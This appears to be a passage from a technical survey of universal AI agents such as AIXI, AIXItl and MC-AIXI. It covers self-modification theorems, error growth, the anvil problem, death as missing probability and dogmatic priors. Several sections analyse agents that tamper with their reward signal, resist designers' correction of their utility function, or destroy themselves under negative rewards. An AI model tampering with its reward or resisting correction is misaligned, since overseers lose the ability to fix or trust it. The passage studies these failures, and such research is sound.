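The hedonistic agent counts a score of 1 at every step. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing carefully whatever happens, so it is indifferent to the offer. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each later one, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Any agent that accepts achieves 1.5 by the original utility function. The ignorant agent's indifference gives it little protection, since an extra 0.01 of immediate utility would make it accept.

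Everitt and colleagues prove both failures in general. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that always installs the constant function is optimal. For an ignorant agent, swapping one modification for another does not change a policy's value, provided that policies do not depend on earlier modifications.

AIXI's formula is of the ignorant kind, because it assumes that the same maximization will choose every later action. Everitt and colleagues remark that dualistic agents are typically ignorant. We can infer that if AIXI could run on hardware that its actions affected, it would be indifferent to damaging its own planner, unless it expected the damage to change its percepts.

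A robot's designers may think of the module that calculates its reward as the agent's goal. In the AIXI model, however, the module is part of the environment, so Everitt and colleagues would class replacing it as wireheading, not self-modification.

### What the theorem about realistic agents protects

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The theorem depends on these conditions:

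- The agent judges the future by its present utility function.
- It correctly predicts how a change to itself would affect its later actions.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs depend on the modifications themselves, so it gets no credit just for making a change.
- Its initial policy maximizes the realistic value exactly.

To see why, suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act worse than its original policy after some possible percept. The agent could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy, which would be at least as good after every percept and better after this one. Because the agent's beliefs give every percept nonzero probability, the new policy has a strictly lower value, and an exact maximizer rejects it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

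The argument holds however small the difference is. If the new policy would lose one point of utility in a one-in-a-million case, its value is a millionth of a point lower. An exact agent would still reject it, but an agent that makes small errors might accept it.

Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that *all* optimal policies of a realistic agent are safe, however the agent breaks ties. Their guarantee covers only histories that the agent reaches, so the agent may adopt code that would behave badly in a situation that the code never brings about.

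"Safe" here means safe for the original utility function. If that function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from interfering with its percepts. In the chess example, the original utility is the reward, so a realistic agent would refuse to change its utility function but might well reprogram the chess server to report a win. A realistic version of AIXI would likewise keep seeking reward, including by tampering with the reward signal.

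Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. They leave open how an agent could learn this.

### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the 2016 model, with realistic values, but drop the requirement that the agent be perfect. First they consider an agent that does not always choose the best action. At the start, the value of its choice is within ε of the best possible, where the value includes everything that its later versions will do. They prove that the expected loss from step t onward, compared with putting the original policy back in charge, is at most

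$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The proof discounts a loss of δ at step t to its value at the start, γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ, which cannot exceed ε. So δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, up to the largest possible loss, 1/(1 − γ). The bound grows exponentially because a discounting agent accepts a larger loss the further off it is. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 now will tolerate a loss of about 0.029 ten steps from now.

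The table shows the bound as a share of the highest possible value, for agents whose initial error is 0.1% of that value (0.01 with γ = 0.9 and 0.1 with γ = 0.99).

| Step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.29% | 0.11% |
| 51 | 19% | 0.17% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.27% |
| 501 | 100% | 15% |
| 701 | 100% | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. It has two actions, a good one with utility 1 and a bad one with utility 0. Each version of the agent installs the next, and all versions up to a certain number take the good action. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent takes the good action for 66 steps and then the bad action forever. Discounted to the first step, the bad actions reduce total utility by only 0.0096, which is within the tolerance, but from step 67 onward the agent loses all the utility it could have obtained.

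The harm can also come early if it is unlikely. Suppose the first percept has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a particular signal, and some code earns nothing after this signal but works perfectly otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the failure would lose 9 units of discounted reward, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may adopt the code. The theorem therefore bounds only the expected loss.

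Self-modification matters here because it removes the planner that kept the error small. An agent that cannot modify itself keeps using its original planner, so if that planner stays within ε of optimal in every situation, the loss at any step is at most ε. A self-modifying agent may switch to a less accurate planner, because the original planner's choice only has to be within ε of optimal when it makes the switch.

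This is a worst-case result, and Tětek and colleagues do not suggest that every such agent would deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can step in to correct it. Whether the result is alarming also depends on what the discount means. If people do care that much less about the future, they lose no more than ε by their own standard. But designers often add a discount just to make planning manageable, and in that case a failure at step 67 is as bad as one today.

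### Errors whose harm does not grow

The other imperfections are a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and too steep a discount. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent still maximizes exactly. Its standard is wrong but stays the same at every step. By that standard it is a perfect realistic agent, so it refuses any change that would make it worse. The harm from these errors therefore has a fixed limit, which is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself.

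The limit is not necessarily small. The table gives the bounds for an error of ε = 0.01, which for beliefs means that the agent misjudges the probability of any set of next percepts by at most 0.01.

| What is slightly wrong | Bound on the loss | γ = 0.9 (highest value 10) | γ = 0.99 (highest value 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Beliefs about the environment | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 99.5 |

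With γ = 0.99, the bound for wrong beliefs guarantees almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives utility 1 at each step until something goes wrong and 0 forever after. One action never fails, and the other fails 2% of the time. The agent believes that both fail 1% of the time, an error of one percentage point for each. It may therefore always take the riskier action, which loses about two-thirds of the highest possible value.

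Discounting too steeply can lose just as much utility. Suppose the correct discount is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It must choose between utility 1 for seven steps and 0 afterward, and utility 0 for seven steps and 1 forever after. By its own discount these are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first. By the correct discount they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so it loses about 86 of a possible 100.

For an agent with all four imperfections, the bounds add up, and only the part due to imperfect choices of action grows with time. Making the agent more patient by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 slows this growth a great deal, but it also raises the bound for wrong beliefs from about 17% of the highest value to over 99% (see the tables).

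### AIXItl and its fixed list

By definition, AIXItl's list of admitted programs never changes, so AIXItl never has to decide whether to modify itself. The definition doesn't cover a physical machine whose memory the agent's actions could affect.

On such a machine, AIXItl would be ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because a program can validly claim the reward it would get if it stayed in control. In the lever example in which another program takes over, an ignorant agent would count the 2.6 that the first program claimed, while a realistic agent would count the 2.2 that AIXItl collects on average. AIXItl as a whole still follows a single rule, so the switch is not self-modification in the 2016 model, but it leads to the same mistake about who will be choosing later.

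Suppose one action would erase the best program from the list, and another has the same effects on the world but leaves the list alone. The validity condition allows the same claimed value for both actions. We can infer that AIXItl might erase the program by accident, and that a small extra reward would be enough to make it erase the program deliberately.

Neither theorem fills this gap. The 2016 theorem applies only to realistic agents that are exactly optimal, and AIXItl is neither realistic nor exactly optimal. The 2020 bound requires a known ε, which Hutter's optimality theorem doesn't provide because it compares only claimed rewards and doesn't limit how far AIXItl's actual reward falls short of the optimum.

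One could try to repair AIXItl by counting a program's claim as valid only if it accounts for the code that the program's action would leave behind. A program that modifies the agent would then achieve at least the value it claimed. But AIXItl follows the program with the largest valid claim, and a program that would leave the code alone may be able to prove only a small part of its own value. AIXItl could therefore still accept a modification that is worse than leaving its code alone.

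The repair would also require proofs about the agent's own successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change only if they can find a proof in its favor. If such an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if the reasoning is too weak, the agent cannot approve obviously good ones. The original AIXItl avoids this problem because it never considers a successor.

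### MC-AIXI and its sampled search

MC-AIXI has the kind of imperfection that can grow, because its sampled search will sometimes choose an action that is worse by the agent's own model. Suppose it has five pulls left on the two levers and runs 500 simulations that start with the doubtful lever and play the remaining pulls perfectly. The average should be 2.6, but about 3% of the time it will fall below 2.5, the value of the steady lever. Another search from the same history might favor the other lever, so the agent is not consistently following a slightly wrong standard.

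But the 2020 bound does not apply to MC-AIXI as it stands, because the bound is for an agent that accounts for what its later versions will do. MC-AIXI's search assumes that the agent will still be maximizing at every later step in the simulation. MC-AIXI is therefore also ignorant by the definitions, and its shortfall in realistic value could be close to the maximum from the first step, even with unlimited simulations.

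The agent might not learn to correct this mistake from experience either. Suppose a good lever always gives a reward of 1 and a bad lever always gives 0. There is also a button that gives 1.1 but makes the agent pull the bad lever for the next three steps. With a horizon of four, the search calculates a total reward of 1.1 + 3 = 4.1 for pressing the button and 4 for pulling the good lever throughout. The agent presses the button and collects 1.1 in four steps. If the history records the pulls that the agent actually made, CTW correctly learns that the bad lever gives 0 and the good lever gives 1. But the search still evaluates the button as if the agent will pull the good lever afterwards, so the agent presses it again as soon as it can.

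If the history instead records the pulls the planner would have chosen, the button seems to make the good lever stop working, and MC-AIXI can learn to avoid the button. So whether the agent learns from the damage could depend on how the engineers log actions. This is also an inference from the definitions.

A realistic version of MC-AIXI would have to simulate its own later decisions. With a horizon of six, each simulated future contains five of them. If the agent runs 500 simulated futures and each decision in them takes 500 simulations, a single real decision requires 1.25 million inner simulations. The inner searches would still be based on the assumption that the agent will go on maximizing. A practical version would have to predict its later behavior with less computation, which would add another source of error.

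The bound of Tětek and colleagues is relevant to this version but does not fit it perfectly. They assume a strict limit on the error, whereas a sampling planner makes mostly small errors and occasionally a large one. They expect the analysis to be quite different for an agent with random errors. The upper bound should still hold if ε is the agent's average loss at the start, since its one-line proof uses only that average. Nobody has measured that average for MC-AIXI.

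A limited planning horizon can lead an agent to modify itself harmfully even if its search is exact. A realistic agent that looks six steps ahead sees nothing wrong with code that will stop working at the seventh. And because the horizon moves forward with the agent, the agent can disagree with its own later versions. Suppose the horizon is two steps, and at step 2 the agent can either take a reward of 1 at once or wait for a reward of 10 at step 3. At step 1 the agent cannot see the 10, so it wants its next version to take the 1, even though that version would see the 10 and wait. A realistic agent at step 1 therefore has a reason to deliberately make a harmful change, by installing code that takes the 1. Both theorems rule this out by assuming that the discount falls by the same factor at every step, which keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time.

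MC-AIXI's forced exploration could also damage its code by chance. Everitt and colleagues point out that random actions usually lower expected utility by the agent's own beliefs, so a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop exploring. In the Tiger game, stopping would spare the agent thousands of encounters with the tiger, but if it stopped too early, it might never learn to play.

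## Death and the agent's place in its own world model

AIXI's formula has no term for the computer that runs it. Critics have long argued that if someone could build AIXI into a robot, the robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. They call this the anvil problem.

### Why AIXI might drop the anvil

AIXI's mixture contains only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so no environment in the mixture contains an exact copy of AIXI. That alone is not very alarming. *Embedded Agency* points out that any agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. People can't predict their own brains in detail either, yet most of them avoid obvious physical dangers.

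The action rule causes more trouble because it feeds each action into the environment programs from outside. Even if a program models every transistor in the robot's computer, the next action arrives on the output wire regardless of the transistors' states. In such a model, the processor does nothing useful. AIXI might therefore unplug it, because it draws power and gives off heat that could damage parts that do matter, such as the output wire or the camera.

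But AIXI's mixture also contains programs in which the actions have no effect once the processor is gone, and the reward is 0 from then on. These programs are computable, and they don't have to model why the actions stop working. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step now, and would earn 0.61 without the processor if the processor were useless. If AIXI assigns probability q to losing all future reward by unplugging the processor, its expected reward per step after unplugging is (1 − q) × 0.61. This is less than 0.6 once q exceeds 1/61, or about 1.6%. The threshold is this low because AIXI would gain so little by unplugging the processor.

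AIXI needs this suspicion before it acts, because the direct evidence comes too late. *The Problem with AIXI* considers whether training could supply it. If AIXI expects an act to end its reward, it will avoid the act even if it has no concept of death. Engineers could also make hardware changes that stop just short of harm, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its arm slow down. But some dangers give no warning. Engineers could train a robot to avoid a cliff by punishing it whenever it goes near, but this wouldn't work for a robot that has to rescue climbers there.

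Nobody has proved that AIXI would or would not destroy itself. Defenders of AIXI add that nobody has argued convincingly that an approximation would destroy itself. Whether one would seems to depend on the approximation.

AIXItl avoids part of the objection because it is computable, so some program in ξ contains an exact copy of it. But each of AIXItl's candidate programs has only t steps per cycle, and the whole agent needs about 2<sup>l</sup> × t, so no candidate has time to simulate the agent step by step. The candidates' claims also still refer to ξ, in which the actions come from outside, so by the definitions the most important part of the objection still applies to AIXItl.

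MC-AIXI-CTW is in danger from anvils, but for reasons that have little to do with AIXI's. It learns only patterns in recent bits, so dropping the anvil is another untried action that it might take at random while exploring. Engineers could reduce the danger by connecting damage sensors to a penalty, which would work somewhat like pain. Because the agent learns from repetition, it could learn from small injuries, provided that they resemble the fatal one.

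### Two games in which the hardware matters

Critics have also devised games that AIXItl loses because of the machine it runs on. In one, a robot named Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another named Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a short program that plainly commits Rob to giving up its cargo. If Rob runs AIXItl, those registers hold parts of AIXItl, which can't change them because it can write only to the output register. Rob therefore never gets the $100, however large AIXItl's limits are and however often the game is repeated, even though a short, fixed list of instructions is enough to win.

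In the other game, each robot gets 2 if both cooperate. Exploiting Omega would give Rob 3, but it requires a long computation that heats Rob's processor. Omega senses the heat and defects, so each robot gets 1. AIXItl runs its enormous list of programs in every cycle, so its processor is always hot and it always gets 1.

One remedy for the first game is to let AIXItl write to its own program registers. After its first action, however, the robot might no longer be running AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. Another suggestion is to keep a protected backup of AIXItl and have it output a complete program, which the robot runs to the end before reloading AIXItl. The robot could then win the trade with AIXItl intact, but the heat would remain a problem. Some defenders reply that the problem is how the agent is connected to its body, and that people cannot rewrite their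 brains or stop them from giving off heat either.

Both games look like ordinary environments to AIXItl. In one, Omega never trades, and in the other, Omega always defects. AIXItl can learn this and choose the best action available. The games reveal a gap in Hutter's optimality theorem, which compares programs by their claims and doesn't account for any effect of their code or heat. They give no reason to think AIXItl would harm itself. MC-AIXI would do no better, since it also controls only its output and runs a full search in every cycle.

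### Recomputing past actions

One proposed repair changes what AIXI's history records. Suppose a magnet near the robot's circuits swaps left and right, so that when AIXI chooses left, the circuits output right and the robot moves right. If the history records the action as "right", nothing unusual seems to have happened. AIXI plans its next action as though someone else had briefly taken over the controls and made a mistake, and it learns nothing about its circuits.

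The repaired agent ignores the recorded actions. From its percepts, it works out what it would have done at each earlier step:

$$a^*_k=\pi\big(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\cdots a^*_{k-1}e_{k-1}\big).$$

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent then plans from the history that contains these recomputed actions. In the example, the history now shows that the agent chose left and saw itself move right while a magnet was nearby. This is evidence about the environment, so hypotheses in which magnets interfere with commands gain weight.

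A theorem makes this precise. Let μ be the true environment and f a rule by which tampering changes the agent's chosen actions. Let μ<sup>f</sup> be an environment that includes the tampering. It receives the chosen action, changes it by f and responds as μ would to the changed action. The repaired agent, with its actions corrupted by f, then receives the same percepts in μ, with the same probabilities, as ordinary AIXI does in μ<sup>f</sup>. If f is computable, μ<sup>f</sup> is in AIXI's mixture, so AIXI can learn about the tampering as it learns about anything else.

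The argument that extends the result from magnets to anvils is less formal. The hope is that after some harmless tampering, the simplest hypotheses will connect the robot's circuits with the effect of its choices, and will imply that crushing the circuits would permanently end that effect. This seems plausible for an agent that generalizes as well as AIXI, but the theorem does not prove it.

The repair also relies on the agent recomputing its past choices exactly. AIXItl is deterministic, so it could do this by running every earlier cycle again. MC-AIXI's search is random, and a second search might select a different action, so MC-AIXI would have to store its choices somewhere safe from tampering. The earlier example of the button that makes an agent pull the bad lever involves the same decision about logging. An agent whose computing power grows might also find that its earlier choices differ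 from those it would make now, mistake the difference for tampering, and conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents tampering. Nobody has shown whether this would happen.

### Treating actions as something to predict

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to let the environment programs produce its actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyze such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It starts with a universal distribution over whole histories, actions included, and predicts the next percept by conditioning:

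$$\xi^{U}(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI gives a hypothesis more weight when that hypothesis predicted the agent's own action. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In the good world, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 whether it presses or not. In the bad world, it presses with probability 0.1 and receives nothing either way. AIXI expects a reward of ½ from either choice. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it presses, even though the button doesn't affect the reward. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent values an action for what it indicates as well as for what it causes.

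Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. For some infinite action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero as the history grows. The corresponding probability under AIXI's mixture always stays above some fixed positive number.

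The failure disappears, at least for deterministic environments, if the distribution has no missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter rescale the chances of the possible next symbols to add up to one, and prove that the rescaled distribution learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops, whatever the actions are. It is not known whether the same holds for environments that involve chance.

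Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions in these theorems because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so no guarantee covers them. But joint AIXI might never take the actions that defeat its learning. Nobody knows whether it behaves sensibly when it chooses its own actions, and neither theorem settles whether it would protect its hardware.

MC-AIXI-CTW avoids this failure. Its trees predict only percepts, and their probabilities already add up to one. If the action and the percept are single bits, the tree that uses only the latest action always predicts the copied bit at least as well as any other tree. We can infer from the estimator's formula that the mixture will learn the copying rule from any sequence of actions.

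Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute constructed in 2015, the most promising alternative. Its environments can use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than its environments, so its mixture can include copies of it. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate this agent ever more closely. It is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself, since its definition already gives it unlimited computing power.

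### Death as missing probability

The claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death is too strong in another way. Its mixture includes environments that may stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After a history h and an action a, that chance in an environment ν is

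$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy chooses actions only after percepts. This is a fairly natural definition of death for such an agent.

Martin and colleagues then prove that one can replace the missing probability with an explicit death percept without changing the value of any policy. The death percept has probability L<sub>ν</sub>, carries a reward of 0, and repeats forever once it has occurred. The original agent thus behaves as if death paid exactly 0, although nobody wrote that number into its definition. (This holds for the definition that counts every reward received, not for Hutter's original one.)

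Because death implicitly counts as zero reward, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Normally it can't, since the constant changes the value of every policy equally. When death is modelled as missing probability, the constant applies only while the agent is alive. Suppose an agent knows its environment, discounts each step by 0.9 and has three options. It can do safe work for a reward of 0.6 per step, do risky work for a reward of 0.9 per step with a 10% chance of death before each reward, or jump off a cliff.

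| Option | Rewards from 0 to 1 | All rewards lowered by 1, death still 0 | All rewards lowered by 1, death included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Risky work | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.57 |
| Jumping | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With rewards from 0 to 1, the agent chooses safe work. When the designer subtracts 1 from each reward, safe work yields −0.4 per step and risky work −0.1, while death still counts as 0. This reverses the agent's ranking of the three options, so it jumps to its death. If death is instead an explicit percept, its reward drops to −1 along with the others, and the original ranking returns.

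Martin and colleagues prove that any agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some option has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that received them would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden act that the agent might find a way around. The paper acknowledges that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die would be a hard design problem.

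### What survivors learn

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate its risk of death without ever observing its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the percept probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe version gains weight relative to the risky one.

For example, suppose the two versions start equally likely and the risky one kills the agent with probability 10% at each step. After surviving 20 steps, the agent gives the risky version a probability of 11%, so it estimates a chance of about 1% that it will die at the next step. If it is in the risky version, the chance is still 10%.

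The updating is correct by Bayes' rule. If 1,000 such agents began in each version, about 122 would be alive in the risky one after 20 steps and all 1,000 in the safe one, so most survivors would be right to believe they were in the safe version. But this does not help an agent in the risky version. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero for the actions it takes, even if the true chance does not.

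The theorem does not extend to actions that AIXI avoids. If AIXI always stays away from a cliff, environments in which the cliff is safe and those in which it is deadly predict the same percepts, so surviving is not evidence for either. AIXI may therefore keep believing that the cliff is deadly, even as it becomes sure that it will live forever on its present course.

### Ignorance instead of death

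In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter develop the other interpretation of the missing probability, that a hypothesis stops making predictions while the world continues. On this interpretation, the agent knows nothing about how to distribute the missing probability among the possible futures, so its beliefs are a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing it.

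Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule for such beliefs, which values each policy by the worst distribution in the set. They calculate this value with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities are not additive. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever after the gap. The pessimistic value then equals the usual one, so the agent behaves as if it feared death.

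The readings give some policies different values when 0 is not the lowest reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, action 1 gives a guaranteed reward of 1 and action 2 gives a risky reward of 2. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1 on every reading, but the value of always taking action 2 depends on the reading.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 | Preferred action |
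|---|---|---|
| Death, which pays 0 | ⅔ | 1 |
| Ignorance, with the lowest possible reward (here 1) assumed | 4/3 | 2 |
| None, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled | 2 | 2 |

The pessimistic rule also removes the reversal under negative rewards. If the lowest possible reward is −1, the worst case after jumping is −1 forever. This gives the values in the last column of the earlier table, so the agent returns to safe work. The suicidal result therefore depends on both the sign of the rewards and what the missing probability means.

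Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities, and do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. A practical advantage of their pessimistic rule is that a program can approximate its value from below if the utilities are non-negative and can also be approximated from below. The usual value may not have this property when rewards can be negative.

### Representing death in a computable agent

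In AIXItl, a program may not claim more than its policy's value under ξ, so ξ's missing probability lowers the maximum claim for dangerous policies. With non-negative rewards, a program whose next action meant certain death under ξ could validly claim no more than zero, and AIXItl would choose any admitted program with a positive claim instead. We can infer that AIXItl avoids such an action as long as at least one program can prove a positive claim for a different action.

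With negative rewards, AIXItl would malfunction before it became suicidal. Its timer assigns a claimed value of zero to any program that runs too long. Zero is normally the lowest claim, but it is the highest if all rewards are negative, so AIXItl would follow a program that had run out of time and act arbitrarily.

A designer could correct this by making the lowest possible value the default. Even then, it would be hard to prove a suicidal program's claim to a value close to zero. The proof would have to show that the environment is likely to stop, but no general method can establish that a silent program will never print another percept. So the theorem about suicidal agents does not carry over to AIXItl in any simple way. The sensible precaution is to shift the rewards, before running AIXItl, so that none is negative.

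MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, has no missing probability, so it expects another percept after every action, including dropping an anvil on itself. If a designer lowers every reward by 1 but keeps the same bit codes, every simulated future of m steps loses exactly m points. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so neither the result about avoiding death nor the one about seeking it has a direct counterpart for this agent.

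To represent death in such an agent, a designer would have to add several things:

- a percept that stands for death and never occurs otherwise;
- a reward for it, which moves with the other rewards if anyone rescales them;
- a rule that nothing else can follow it;
- evidence about which actions lead to it.

CTW could learn only roughly that death is permanent. Suppose percepts have eight bits and the designer trains the agent on 100 examples in which one death percept follows another. Even the tree with exactly the right context would then give each bit of the next death percept a probability of 0.995, leaving about a 4% chance per step of coming back to life. The designer could more simply program the search to end a simulated future at death and count the death reward for each remaining step.

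Evidence about death is harder to supply, because the agent's own records never contain its death. If the agent has survived an action 20 times, a context-tree leaf for that action puts the chance of death at 1/42, or about 2%, even if the true risk is 10%. After 50 survivals, the estimate is about 1%. So once a designer adds a death percept, MC-AIXI-CTW develops something like the false confidence that Martin and colleagues found in AIXI.

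Records from other machines could correct this. If 100 similar robots had each taken the action once and ten had died, the same leaf would estimate the risk of death at 10.4%. But someone has to collect those records, or simulate the deaths, before the agent takes the action itself.

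## Dependence on the prior and the loss of optimality

The universal prior depends on the universal computer U that runs the environment programs, and AIXI's definition allows any such computer. In the two-lever example, a few extra bits in one program determine whether AIXI ever tries the doubtful lever. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some positive constant, some choice of U makes AIXI follow that policy.

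Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of universal computer U. Solomonoff's method makes at most a constant multiple of K mistakes when predicting a computable sequence of bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Changing U increases K by at most the length of a translator between the two machines, which is the same for every sequence. A predictor also sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can learn from each mistake, whereas AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If AIXI's prior keeps it from taking an action, it may never get the evidence that would correct the prior.

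### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any computable policy π, which serves as the dogma. They define a "hell" environment ν. While the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ assigns to them. From the first deviation onward, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then define a new mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

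The second term gives every computable environment some positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture like any other. (The weights add up to less than one, which the theory permits.)

As long as the agent obeys, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept. By Bayes' rule, their relative weights then never change. Hell keeps a posterior probability of 1/(1 + ε), and ξ keeps the remaining ε/(1 + ε). Obeying has the same value under both, so its value under ξ′ is simply its value under ξ. Deviating is worth 0 in hell and at most 1 under ξ, so after any obedient history h,

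$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h,\text{deviate})\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon .$$

Whenever ξ gives obeying a value above ε, obeying is therefore the only optimal action.

With ε = 0.01, hell has a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, and deviating is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Let the dogma be "always pull the steady lever", which gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Since 0.5 exceeds 0.0099, AIXI pulls the steady lever forever. It would not switch even if it watched another machine collect a reward of 1 from the doubtful lever ten thousand times, because the hell environment predicts those observations exactly as well as ξ does. A single pull of the doubtful lever followed by any reward would refute hell, but AIXI never makes that pull. It abandons the dogma only if the expected value of obeying falls close to ε or below it.

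| ε | Probability of hell while the agent obeys | Most that deviating can be worth | Extra bits for ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 10 |

The last column gives Leike and Hutter's upper bound on the length of the translator that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine. Seven extra bits cause a predictor to make at most a few more mistakes, but they can make AIXI follow the policy favored by the dogmatic machine for its whole lifetime.

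Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a machine is unnatural, but no accepted definition of a natural machine rules it out. Requiring short translators to and from some reference machine would do little to exclude it, because the translator in one direction is only seven bits long and the other needs little more than a description of π and of the machine itself. Choosing the reference machine also raises the same question of what counts as natural. Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that AIXI behaves well whatever U is, but it doesn't show that AIXI would be dogmatic if U were an everyday programming language.

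The length of the planning horizon also matters. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, with a dogma that gets only every third bit right. With a long horizon, obeying is worth about ⅓, so AIXI keeps to the dogma and does worse than random guessing. With a horizon of one step, AIXI learns to predict the sequence. We can see why from the proof. Whenever AIXI expects the dogma's next answer to be wrong, obeying is worth almost nothing within the horizon, so hell no longer deters it from disobeying.

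Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. With two actions, the universal Turing machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions. All keys have equal weight, so AIXI expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends on how it breaks ties. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if AIXI's lifetime increases without a change of machine.

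### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Researchers had proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, but Leike and Hutter's results undermine most of these optimality claims. One claim is that AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which is true by definition when the agent and the score weight environments by the same universal prior.

AIXI can score close to the minimum when its prior differs from the one used to score it. The worst possible policy minimizes reward, just as AIXI maximizes it. No program computes this policy exactly, but a program can store its actions for the first few thousand steps, and discounting makes later steps nearly irrelevant. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for that program's policy, it takes the same actions.

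One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the prior used to score it. If the new prior gives probability 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, then AIXI scores at most ε, while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε. Conversely, every computable policy, including AIXItl's and the policy of doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

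Pareto optimality is even weaker. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that *every* policy has it when the environments include all the computable ones.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. Then A and B must choose different actions after some history that is possible under both. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to store one history and one action. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption.

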